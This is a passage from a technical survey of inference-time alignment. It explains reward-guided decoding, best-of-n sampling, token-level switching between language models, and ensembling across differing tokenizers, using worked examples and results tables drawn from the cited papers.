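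The size of that gap is uncertain because An and colleagues probably scored the methods on small, different sets of texts. The accuracies for GeDi are all multiples of 1/77, while those for plain prompting are multiples of 1/97.

### Reusing an ordinary reward model

Developers who do preference training often already have a reward model, and *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses one unchanged to guide decoding. At each step, it appends each of the base model's k most likely tokens to the prefix, scores the k resulting fragments with the reward model, and adds w times each score to that token's logit.

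With k = 10, w = 1.5 and a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the base model, the average reward on a set of dialogues was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The same reward model both steered and scored the responses, which favours the method. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the steered responses at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons.

The best weight depends on the task, partly because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. In its tests of ARGS, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a weight of 1 on one benchmark and 0.5 on four others. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the balance between a reward and a safety cost from a safety constraint, so the developer doesn't have to tune it by hand.

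Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, even though a larger w puts more emphasis on the reward. They suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole response. The reward model was trained on finished responses, but ARGS applies it to partial ones.

### What score should an unfinished reply get?

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the average reward of the finished response if the base model continues from there:

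$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base},\; y \text{ starts with } s}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

At each step, the distribution proportional to p<sub>base</sub>(v) e<sup>λV(s,v)</sup> is provably the unique best trade-off between a high value V and a low KL divergence from the base model. λ sets the weight of the value.

Suppose the ticket office's reward model gives 10 to a courteous letter with the correct refund, 4 to a bare "£51", 0 to a courteous letter without an amount, and −3 to the single word "Thank", which would be a terrible reply. After "Thank", the base model writes the correct letter 70% of the time and omits the amount 30% of the time. After "£51", it always stops. The value of "Thank" is therefore 7 and that of "£51" is 4, so the guide should favour "Thank". ARGS would compare −3 with 4 and favour "£51".

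The value also depends on the base model. If another model left out the amount 70% of the time, the value of "Thank" would be 3 and the guide should rank "£51" higher. The reward model is the same in both cases, so no fixed rule for scoring fragments can be correct for every base model.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that training a reward model on finished responses leaves the scores of fragments undetermined. The model usually learns from pairs of finished responses, and its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so any scores for shorter fragments fit the training data equally well. In their example, a reward model gives every fragment 0 and only the finished response its full reward. Its training loss can be perfect, but steering with it has no effect until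 the last token.

The theorem shows what can happen, but in practice reward models transfer some of what they have learned to fragments. ARGS beat unguided sampling in all three of Rashid and colleagues' main tests.

Choosing the highest-scoring token at each step can fail even when the scorer rates each unfinished text sensibly as a text in its own right. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, give a condition under which choosing the best token at each step leads to the best text: adding the same token to two texts of equal length must never widen the gap in quality between them. Refund amounts can break this condition if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. If the correct refund is £51, "£5" and "£1" are both wrong, but adding "1" to each gives the correct £51 and the wrong £11. Shin and colleagues also show that, without any such structure,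 learning to choose good tokens from feedback on finished texts becomes exponentially harder as the maximum length grows.

### Ways to learn the right score

The most direct way to estimate a candidate token's value is to generate the rest of the response after it and score the result, but this is very slow. Transfer-Q, which tries ten candidates at each step, took 130.5 seconds to generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter base model, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS. Even then, Transfer-Q continued each candidate by only 20 tokens, so the reward model was still often scoring incomplete responses.

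A guide can instead learn to predict the final reward from each prefix, as FUDGE's classifier predicts the final label. Texts that share a prefix can receive different rewards, and predicting their average minimizes the squared error. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this kind of training leads towards the correct value function if the base model generated the training texts. If the texts come from elsewhere, the guide learns to predict the average reward of continuations from those sources instead.

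Their alternative, CD-Q, can learn from existing texts. It trains the score of each prefix towards the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For a finished response, the target is the actual reward instead, and repeated training carries this information back to earlier prefixes.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) also trains its reward model to predict the final score at every prefix. The reward model processes text in one direction only, so it can save computation by reusing stored results for the prefix, as language models do.

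Rashid and colleagues apply the usual pairwise training to fragments of responses. They cut both responses to the same length and label the fragment of the preferred response as better. This label is often uninformative, since a good and a bad response may both begin with "I". With unlimited data, however, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that a response starting with one would be preferred to a response starting with the other. This probability is based on the responses in the preference data, so the scores can still be wrong for a base model that continues the fragments differently.

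They compared methods on summaries of Reddit posts, dialogues, and UltraFeedback, a varied set of instructions. A separate reward model scored the finished responses, and the table gives the average rewards over 100 prompts. The standard errors for most methods are about 0.2 in the first two columns and 0.1 in the third.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
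| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Guide trained on fragments | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 finished responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries, though part of the gain came from sampling, because the score was 2.06 with greedy decoding, which ARGS uses. On dialogues, the advantage over ARGS was smaller than the standard error. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) from 31.7 to 29.4, while the fragment-trained guide raised it to 33.2. This is weak evidence because the standard errors were above 3.

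None of these methods can exactly reproduce preference training. To reach the optimum over whole responses, the guide would have to average e<sup>λr</sup> over all continuations instead of averaging r. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, but with λ = 1 the averages of e<sup>r</sup> are 2.72 and 4.19. Rashid and colleagues note that the time needed to compute such a sum over continuations exactly grows exponentially with response length. They prove that their rule corresponds to a ratio of two different preference-trained models, one for fragments that include the new token and one for fragments without it.

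### A reward model that scores every token at once

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the guide as a language model and define the reward of a response as its log-probability under that model:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log p_r(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The guide is trained on ordinary pairs of finished responses so that preferred responses get higher total scores. At each step it runs once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program then applies the product rule with the guide as the second member, multiplying the distributions as p<sub>base</sub>(v) · p<sub>r</sub>(v)<sup>1/β</sup> and rescaling the result.

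Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities doesn't, in principle, limit which preferences between responses they can represent. For any reward r, the distribution proportional to e<sup>r(x,y)</sup> has log-probabilities that differ from r only by a constant for each prompt x, and this constant doesn't change which responses are better.

The design also removes the freedom in fragment scores that Rashid and colleagues' theorem describes. Because the guide's next-token probabilities must sum to one, its scores for finished responses determine its scores for every fragment. The fragment scores are still incorrect because, in the ideal case, p<sub>r</sub> sums e<sup>r</sup> over all continuations with equal weight, while the correct score weights each continuation by how likely the base model is to write it.

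Xu and colleagues compared several methods with direct preference optimisation on 300 dialogue prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM won 48.0% of its comparisons and lost 45.1%, while ARGS won 24.4% and lost 70.7%. ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS. On AlpacaEval 2, using GenARM with a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu2-70B closed more than 70% of the gap between that model and its preference-trained version.

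The table compares the cost of the main methods.

| Method | Source of the guide's factor | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Gradients from a small classifier | 3 to 10 rounds of forward and backward passes through the base model |
| GeDi | One language model with two labels | 2 runs of a small model |
| FUDGE | Classifier trained on prefixes | Up to 200 scores from a light classifier |
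| Controlled decoding | Learned value function | 1 run of the value model |
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model | 1 score per candidate, often 10 |
| GenARM | Reward model built as a language model | 1 run of the reward model |

The added computation depends on the guide's size relative to the base model as much as on the number of times the guide runs. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token with the same guide adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large, but 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B.

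Later work builds on GenARM's design. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) also scores the whole vocabulary in one run, but trains the guide to prefer prefixes that can lead to the best responses. These scores are more optimistic than an average over possible continuations, because the base model may rarely write the best one. To handle several goals, GenARM multiplies the base model's distribution by one guide per goal, each raised to its own exponent. *PARM* (2025) replaces these guides with a single one whose parameters depend on the chosen balance between goals, and *UniARM* (2026) develops this approach further.

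### Steering only some of the tokens

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results for value models. It first compares guides that steer every token, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 everyday instructions. The scores come from a separate reward model, and higher is better.

| Base model and prompts | No guide | ARGS | Transfer-Q | Value model, every prefix trained towards the final reward | Value model, only the average over prefixes trained |
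|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful prompts | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful prompts | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS and Transfer-Q made responses to everyday instructions worse than no steering, so a reward model that works well on finished responses can still do harm when used for steering. Comparing these methods with the value models is less fair, because Hu and colleagues trained the value models on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS and Transfer-Q used reward models as small as the base models.

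The last column comes from a new training objective. Hu and colleagues found that training every prefix towards the same final reward tended to give nearly equal scores to all prefixes of a response, which provides little guidance for decoding. Their objective requires only that the prefix scores average to the final reward. It worked better in all four tests, but it lacks the guarantee that Mudgal and colleagues proved for the older objective. A model could satisfy the new objective by giving 0 to every unfinished prefix and a large score to the finished response, much like the reward model in Rashid and colleagues' example.

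Hu and colleagues then applied the guide only when the base model was uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its next-token distribution, −Σ p(v) log p(v), exceeded a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1. With natural logarithms, three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10, so the program would steer. The distribution of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the first example has an entropy of 0.90, so the program would not steer, and "No" would stay the most likely opening even though the choice matters.

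In most tests, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results, and steering more than that sometimes made them worse. The value model's scores are noisy, so correcting a token that the base model already predicts with confidence is more likely to do damage. On most benchmarks, pretrained Qwen3 models steered at 20% to 40% of tokens matched or beat the instruction-tuned versions. Pretrained Llama-3 models wrote less fluently, so they caught up with their instruction-tuned versions only on safety. The reward model used for grading belongs to the same series as the one used for training and may share that model's errors, though GPT-4o gave similar rankings in the settings that Hu and colleagues rechecked.

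### Choosing among finished responses instead

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model scores only complete responses. The base model generates n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This takes n times the base model's computation for a single response, and users see nothing until all n are complete.

Best-of-n, which samples several responses and keeps the best, is often hard to beat. In Rashid and colleagues' table, the best of 10 scored far above every guide on dialogues and UltraFeedback. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, it also beat the fragment-trained guide just over half the time on both. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering every token barely improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of dialogues, while best-of-n improved them the most. Their value models were also less accurate than the reward model they were trained on. Given two finished responses,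 the value models picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

Other results favour guides. GenARM beat best-of-16 at every model size that Xu and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation by steering about 20% of tokens. However, they used their value model to pick the best of the 8 responses. A value model may be bad at evaluating finished responses, as Mudgal and colleagues found, so an ordinary reward model might have made best-of-8 stronger. The evidence for GenARM is better on this point because the best-of-16 baseline used a reward model trained on finished responses.

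Best-of-n can only select from responses the base model generates. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16, so it stays close to the original distribution. This protects fluency but makes rare responses hard to reach. If one response in 1,000 is good enough, 16 attempts produce one less than 2% of the time. GPT-2 Medium never completed a couplet correctly in 154 attempts, while FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Picking the best of ten GPT-2 Medium attempts would probably have helped little.

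A high score can also reflect an error in the reward model, and sampling more responses turns up more such errors. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-n is statistically optimal for winning pairwise comparisons but still has this weakness. They propose a variant that provably removes it.

Mudgal and colleagues found a useful compromise between scoring single tokens and scoring complete responses, which is to score blocks of tokens. The base model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the value model picks one, and the process repeats. When the goal was longer responses, choosing among 6 continuations per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. On dialogues, larger blocks generally worked better, which fits the view that short fragments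 are hard to score.

Blockwise selection also worked with PaLM 2 models larger than the one used to train the value model, and did about as well as best-of-n. In theory, values depend on the base model, but related models apparently continue texts similarly enough to share a value model. When the value model guided a preference-trained model, 8 continuations per block matched what the original base model achieved with 32.

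## Letting models take turns token by token

Token-level switching picks one of several models to supply each token and uses that model's probabilities unchanged. After "We will refund £", averaging the ticket office's two models gave "51" a probability of 0.55. Switching gives it 0.9 if the program picks the mathematics model for this token and 0.2 if it picks the politeness model. Picking by coin toss gives 0.55 again, because a random pick is equivalent to averaging. Any gain over averaging therefore has to come from the rule that picks the model. A wrong pick also affects later tokens. If the politeness model writes "50", the wrong amount becomes part of both models' prefix, and the mathematics model can only continue from it.

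### Learning when to call another model

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, train a small base model to pass some tokens to an assistant, which is usually larger or more specialised. Their system, Co-LLM, adds one linear layer to the base model. From the base model's internal activity after the prefix s, the layer computes g(s), the probability that the assistant should write the next token. During training, the probability of the correct token v is

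$$p(v \mid s) = (1 - g(s))\, p_{\text{base}}(v \mid s) + g(s)\, p_{\text{assistant}}(v \mid s)$$

This is an average whose weights depend on the prefix. Training raises the averaged probability of the correct tokens. Nobody has to label which model should write each token, so the choice of model is a hidden variable, one that is absent from the training data. If the assistant gives a correct token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2, increasing g(s) raises the average, so the layer learns to call the assistant after similar prefixes. Training also adjusts the base model, but the assistant stays frozen, and training needs only its probability for each correct token.

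During generation, the program calls the assistant whenever g(s) exceeds a threshold, which the developer tunes for each task. The chosen model generates its most probable token. Shen and colleagues tested this with a 7B Llama-2 model as the base and the pretrained 70B version as the assistant. The table gives scores in per cent. MATH consists of competition problems.

| System | GSM8K | MATH | Medical questions | AlpacaEval |
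|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained 70B alone | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuned 7B alone | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 69.3 |
| Random switching | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 | 46.3 |
| Token with the higher probability | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 | 64.1 |
| Co-LLM | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 | 71.9 |
| Proxy-tuning | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 | 72.3 |
| Fine-tuned 70B alone | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 | 78.6 |

Random switching did much worse than the fine-tuned 7B model alone, although it worked well for Fu and colleagues. Each of their two models solved about 80% of GSM8K problems, whereas the pretrained 70B model solves 13.5%, probably because it often fails to answer in the required form. Greedy decoding under the maximum rule (fourth row) runs both models for every token and still did worse than Co-LLM on all four tests.

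Proxy-tuning did better than Co-LLM on all four, but it needs more computation. For each token, it runs the large model once and a small model twice. Co-LLM runs the small model once and the large model only for the tokens it hands to the large model. The GSM8K scores come from 200 problems, so the gap between 45.0% and 52.5% is 15 problems.

The ranking changes when the models come from different fields. With Llemma-34B, a model pretrained on mathematics, as the assistant, Co-LLM scored 43.5% on GSM8K and 24.5% on MATH. Proxy-tuning the same large model scored 30.0% and 20.9% with a pair of Llama models, and 58.5% and 23.7% with a pair of Llemma models. Co-LLM therefore depends less on how well the models match. However, a fine-tuned Llemma-7B scored 43.5% and 23.5% by itself, so a developer who can fine-tune that model doesn't need the 34B assistant for these tests.

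Calling the assistant more often helps only up to a point. In one example, the task is to evaluate a³ · a² when a = 5. The base model alone answers 125. When the assistant writes 40% of the tokens, the two models produce the correct answer, 3125. The assistant alone doesn't solve the problem, because it has had no instruction tuning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on validation sets for mathematics and medicine, where accuracy was highest when both models wrote some of the tokens.

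Co-LLM cannot revise a token once it has generated it. For example, in a recipe for a Georgian dish, one bad token from the assistant model led to an endless list of chopped herbs.

### Choosing the token with the highest expected reward

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model instead of a trained switch to choose which model supplies each token. At each step, every model proposes 10 tokens. Each token's score is the expected reward of the finished response if the model that proposed it also writes the rest, minus a KL penalty for that model's distance from a reference model. The program adds the highest-scoring token to the prefix and repeats the process. This method needs no training, but estimating the expected rewards requires extra generation at every step.

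In seven tests, Chakraborty and colleagues used Collab to combine two preference-trained models of about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4 compared the results with those of each model steered alone by the same kind of reward estimate, and Collab won or tied 55% to 72% of these comparisons. Against the better of two finished responses, one from each model, it won or tied 50% to 74%. Because these figures include ties, Collab lost at least as often as it won where the figure was 50%. When a user asked for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 in one conversation, both models alone answered −10, while Collab answered 0.

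The models have to differ for switching between them to work. Two similar models gave a low reward, and adding more diverse models raised it.

The score is inaccurate because it assumes that the model that proposed a token will write the rest of the reply, which it usually doesn't. Chakraborty and colleagues call the score a "crude proxy" for the correct value, which would have to account for all later switches. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed case in which this error makes the reply worse. In the ticket office example, suppose a reply has 30 tokens. Each of the first 10 earns a point if it is the politeness model's choice, and each of the last 20 earns a point if it is the mathematics model's. Switching after 10 tokens would earn 30 points. But at the start, the politeness model scores 10 and the mathematics model scores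 20, because each score assumes no switch. If each model proposes only its top token, the rule picks the mathematics model every time and earns 20.

### Hand-written triggers between a model and its aligned version

A simple rule for taking turns may be enough when the two models are versions of the same model. Preference training improves responses but makes them more alike. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from two versions of Llama-3-8B. The pretrained version averaged 8.13 responses with distinct meanings and a reward of 1.28, while the aligned version averaged 2.58 distinct responses and a reward of 7.62.

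BACo switches between the pretrained and aligned versions of a model to get both variety and quality. It needs no training, only a rule for choosing between them based on their next-token predictions. One rule uses the pretrained model when its most probable token has a probability below a threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. Another uses the aligned model for punctuation and formatting. The most successful rule checks for punctuation first and then applies the probability threshold. Raising the threshold gives more tokens to the pretrained model and makes the responses more varied.

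BACo also needs some safeguards. The aligned model always writes the first token, and the program switches models only between words, so neither model has to finish a word the other began. A response can end only when the end marker is the aligned model's most likely token.

Wang and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted diversity against quality for 22 combinations of metrics. The table gives the average area under the resulting curves on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers. A larger area means a better range of trade-offs.

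| Rule | All diversity metrics | Metrics of meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Probability threshold | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Function words to the aligned model | 0.401 | 0.382 |
| Punctuation, then probability threshold | 0.474 | 0.452 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.278 | 0.254 |

Random switching beat both single triggers, even on metrics of meaning. Since random switching is close to averaging, most of the benefit seems to come from mixing a pretrained model with its aligned version, and the best rule adds a little more. Wang and colleagues object that random switching never gave the best trade-off on semantic entropy, one of the metrics of meaning. But the choice of models mattered more than the rule, since the area fell from 0.474 to 0.014 when they applied the best rule to two aligned models.

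Four annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model at settings where a reward model scored the two about equally. On NoveltyBench, they rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model's at 2.83, and judged BACo's responses more diverse for 79% of prompts. On real user conversations, the quality ratings were closer, at 3.83 and 3.44. BACo took 22.9 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model, and used almost twice the memory. At high thresholds, it also tended to end responses too early.

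### An aligned opening, then one handover

In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) switch models only once. A small aligned model writes the opening, and a large pretrained base model writes the rest. They had found that large pretrained models rarely begin a response the way people prefer, but continue such a beginning well. The perplexity of good responses under these models fell most steeply over the first tokens.

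The small model, Pilot-3B, drafts the opening of the response, up to 512 tokens. The large model then computes its own probability for each drafted token, and these probabilities are averaged with a geometric mean over each run of six tokens. The large model takes over at the first point where this mean reaches 0.8. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.4 give a mean of 0.79, so the draft would continue.

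With Llama-3.1-70B as the large model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 2.5% to 23.7%. The share of truthful and informative answers to misleading questions rose from 45.9% to 85.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, from 82.3% to 82.5%. The time per token was about the same as for the large model alone.

The comparison with other methods omits Pilot-3B alone, which is a serious gap. Song and colleagues found that results on AlpacaEval 2 improved as they raised the handover threshold, which let the small model write more. Some of the gain may therefore come from Pilot-3B itself, as with the small tuned models in proxy-tuning. On mathematics, the continuing model clearly determined the result. Pilot-3B alone solves 77.3% of GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-2B alone solves 33.6%. When Pilot-3B wrote the opening and Gemma-2-2B continued, the pair solved 39.1%. The handover on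 mathematics problems usually came early, so Gemma-2-2B did most of the reasoning.

### Picking an expert and correcting it

In all these methods, the output at each step can only be a token that one of the models proposes. Xiong and colleagues' FusionRoute loosens this restriction. Its router is a language model with a linear layer that scores each of several experts. At each step, FusionRoute picks the expert with the highest score and adds the router's logits to the expert's. This is the product rule with both weights equal to 1, so FusionRoute combines switching with blending. If the expert gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the router gives them 0.2 and 0.6, the products are 0.10 and 0.24, so the second token scores higher.

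Xiong and colleagues train the router in two phases. The first uses 200,000 examples of prompts with good responses. The router learns to predict the next token, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and to score the experts. To teach it scoring, they add up the experts' log-probabilities, weighted by the router's scores, and train the router to raise the resulting probability of the correct token. They do this only at positions where the experts' top tokens differ, because the others contain no information about which expert to pick.

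The second phase trains the router to correct the experts, using 100,000 pairs of better and worse responses. It applies direct preference optimisation to the combined log-probabilities but updates only the router. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(a + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), a measures how strongly the router favours the better response, and b measures how strongly the experts do. With a = 0, the factor is 0.05 if the experts already favour the better response with b = 3, and 0.73 if they favour the worse one with b = −1. The router therefore learns mostly from pairs that the experts get wrong. Because these updates could worsen the choice of expert, they don't change the scoring layer, and training also includes another 100,000 examples of the kind used in the first phase.

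### Why picking among fixed experts can fail

Xiong and colleagues prove that no rule for picking experts can guarantee near-optimal output without strong assumptions. This holds even when the rule is given, for every possible next token, the total reward that a perfect writer could still earn after it. The theorem also assumes that some sequence of picks earns nearly the maximum reward, and that after any prefix that can still lead to an excellent response, at least one expert has a nearly optimal next token.

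The proof constructs a case in which this information is useless. Suppose three experts take turns writing a 20-token response, with each token worth up to 1 point. One secret sequence of picks for the first 10 tokens lets the experts go on to earn full points. After any other sequence, the experts' tokens earn nothing from the 12th token on. A perfect writer could still earn full points after every sequence by using tokens that no expert would write. The values given to the rule are therefore identical for all 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences, so it has no way to identify the secret one. For at least one choice of secret sequence, the rule will earn about 11 of the 20 points on average.

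The guarantee holds again if, after every prefix, including bad ones, at least one expert has a nearly optimal next token. If each token then lowers the reward by at most Δ, a response of T tokens loses at most TΔ. This is a strong requirement, since a prefix may contain mistakes that no expert has learned to recover from.

The theorem describes a worst case, and real experts may be far from it. It also covers only rules that are based on the reward a perfect writer could get. A rule that tried out the experts' own continuations would have more information but need much more computation.

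Adding the router's logits helps because the combination can favour a token that no expert would choose. Xiong and colleagues prove that if the combined distribution is always close to the optimal one, the loss in reward is small. But this assumes that training has succeeded, and the same bound would hold for a single fine-tuned model that came equally close. They justify the router by arguing that correcting a good expert is easier than learning the whole task, a claim that only experiments can test.

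They used three experts, one each for mathematics, coding and following instructions, in versions based on Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The table shows the average accuracy on five benchmarks: two for mathematics, two for coding and one for following instructions. Task arithmetic and DARE merge the experts' weights. The fine-tuned model was trained on the same data as the router but uses no experts.

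| System | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics expert | 0.426 | 0.398 |
| Coding expert | 0.430 | 0.350 |
| Instruction expert | 0.512 | 0.290 |
| DARE | 0.368 | 0.224 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.424 | 0.268 |
| Best of the experts' full responses | 0.466 | 0.408 |
| Collab | 0.502 | 0.360 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.536 | 0.394 |
| FusionRoute without added logits | 0.522 | 0.384 |
| FusionRoute | 0.566 | 0.426 |

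FusionRoute had the highest average in both model families. Its lead was smaller with Gemma-2, where a reward model that picked among the experts' full responses came within 0.018. Collab did worse than the best single expert in both families. Xiong and colleagues ran the merging methods at default settings, so those methods might have done better with tuning.

The fine-tuned model is the most informative comparison, because the router is itself a language model trained on 300,000 examples and 100,000 preference pairs. FusionRoute beat the fine-tuned model by about 0.03 in both families, but scored below it without the added logits. So a developer with this much training data would have done better to fine-tune one model than to train a router that only picks experts. The version without added logits also skipped the second phase of training, so its lower score can't be attributed to the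 missing logits alone.

FusionRoute also runs two models for every token, the router and an expert. Sending each benchmark to its best expert would have averaged 0.582 for Llama-3 and 0.446 for Gemma-2, calculated from the individual scores. But that requires knowing in advance which expert suits each task, the problem request routing is meant to solve.

### The best token depends on which model continues

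When a large model supplies a single token for a small one, the small model has to continue from it. Suppose a small model is working out the refund for three of 12 tickets at £17 each. The large model gives "204", the start of "204 − 153", a slightly higher probability than "3", the start of "3 × 17". Both calculations give £51. But if the small model gets the subtraction right 40% of the time and the multiplication 90% of the time, "3" is the better token.

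In *FutureBridge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose such tokens. Qwen3-1.7B writes the solution. When the entropy of its next-token distribution is unusually high, the program calls Qwen3-32B for its 8 most likely tokens, at most eight times per problem. The program adds the small model's top 8 and removes duplicates, which leaves about 13 candidates. A separately trained scorer picks one, and the small model continues from there.

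To train the scorer, Li and colleagues have the large model solve each training problem from the same prefix, and keep only solutions with correct answers. They then put each candidate c in the place of the solution's first token and measure how well the small model predicts the H tokens that follow, f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>H</sub>:

$$B(c) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p_{\text{small}}(f_h \mid s, c, f_1, \dots, f_{h-1})$$

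A high value means the candidate makes a correct continuation easy for the small model to write. Li and colleagues chose H = 64 using validation problems. Doubling it to 128 raised average accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The scorer learns to predict the ranking from the prefix and the candidate alone, because no correct solution is available during use.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by adding the top-ranked candidate and letting the small model finish the solution. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

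| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's probability | 84.1 | 62.4 | 27.8 |
| Large model's probability | 87.0 | 67.5 | 32.2 |
| FutureBridge | 93.5 | 74.4 | 38.9 |

The large model's most probable token was better than the small model's, and the token FutureBridge chose was better still. But Li and colleagues report elsewhere that only 88.2% of the GSM8K prefixes had any candidate that led to a correct answer, while FutureBridge reached 93.5%. The two figures can't come from the same set of prefixes, which weakens this evidence.

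Over five mathematics benchmarks, the small model averaged 37.3% alone and 50.4% with FutureBridge, which used 4.8 requests per problem and took 3.3 times as long. Ranking the same candidates by the large model's probability averaged 47.2%. Surprisingly, a few well-chosen tokens also did better than letting the large model write everything after the first request, which averaged 48.4%. The comparison lacks a score for Qwen3-32B alone, which would help explain this result.

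The choice of token mattered more when the small model was weaker. S2T, an earlier method in which the large model ranks the small model's top 8 tokens, came within 1.2 percentage points of FutureBridge with Qwen3-1.7B. With Qwen3-0.6B, it was 7.2 points behind, scoring 36.5% to FutureBridge's 43.6%.

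## Combining models that split text differently

Most of the methods so far need models that share a vocabulary. Suppose two models continue the sentence "When the office refused a refund, she felt". Model 1 has "unhappy" as a single token, while model 2 splits it into "un" and "happy". The table shows each model's probabilities for the next token and their averages when tokens are matched by spelling.

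| | "unhappy" | "un" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | not in vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

After "un", model 2 gives "happy" 0.9 and "well" 0.1, so its probability for the whole word "unhappy" is 0.54. Both models rate "unhappy" above "fine", but greedy decoding from the average picks "fine". Model 2's 0.60 for "un" covers both "unhappy" and "unwell", whereas model 1's 0.60 is for "unhappy" alone. Averaging whole words would give "unhappy" 0.57, "fine" 0.40 and "unwell" 0.03. Multiplying the token probabilities does even worse than averaging them, because each model gives almost no probability to the token the other uses to start "unhappy", so almost all the probability goes to "fine".

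How often models split words differently depends on the models. In *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) split 5,000 common English words with the tokenizers of several popular models, and every pair agreed on more than 90% of the words. With the same word list, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) found in *When to Ensemble* that InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 agreed on only 40% to 60%, while Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 agreed on more than 99%.

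### Matching tokens by spelling

Yu and colleagues' method, GaC, takes the union of all the models' vocabularies and sets each model's probability to zero for any token it lacks. It then averages the distributions, samples a token, and uses each model's tokenizer to convert that token into the model's own pieces. This is the calculation in the table above, so GaC does not correct that error. Yu and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare enough to ignore.

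GaC worked well for models of similar ability. Together, Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B averaged 71.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the better model alone. When Yu and colleagues paired Llama-3-70B with the weaker Qwen1.5-72B, the average fell slightly to 68.0%.

*Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces UniTE, which compares only the most likely tokens from each model. If a model lacks one of these tokens, UniTE splits it with that model's tokenizer and uses the probability of the first piece. In the example, model 2 lacks "unhappy", so UniTE uses its 0.60 for "un". The score for "unhappy" becomes 0.60, which beats "fine" at 0.40. But that score is too high, because model 2's 0.60 also covers "unwell", and UniTE counts the same 0.60 towards "un" as well.

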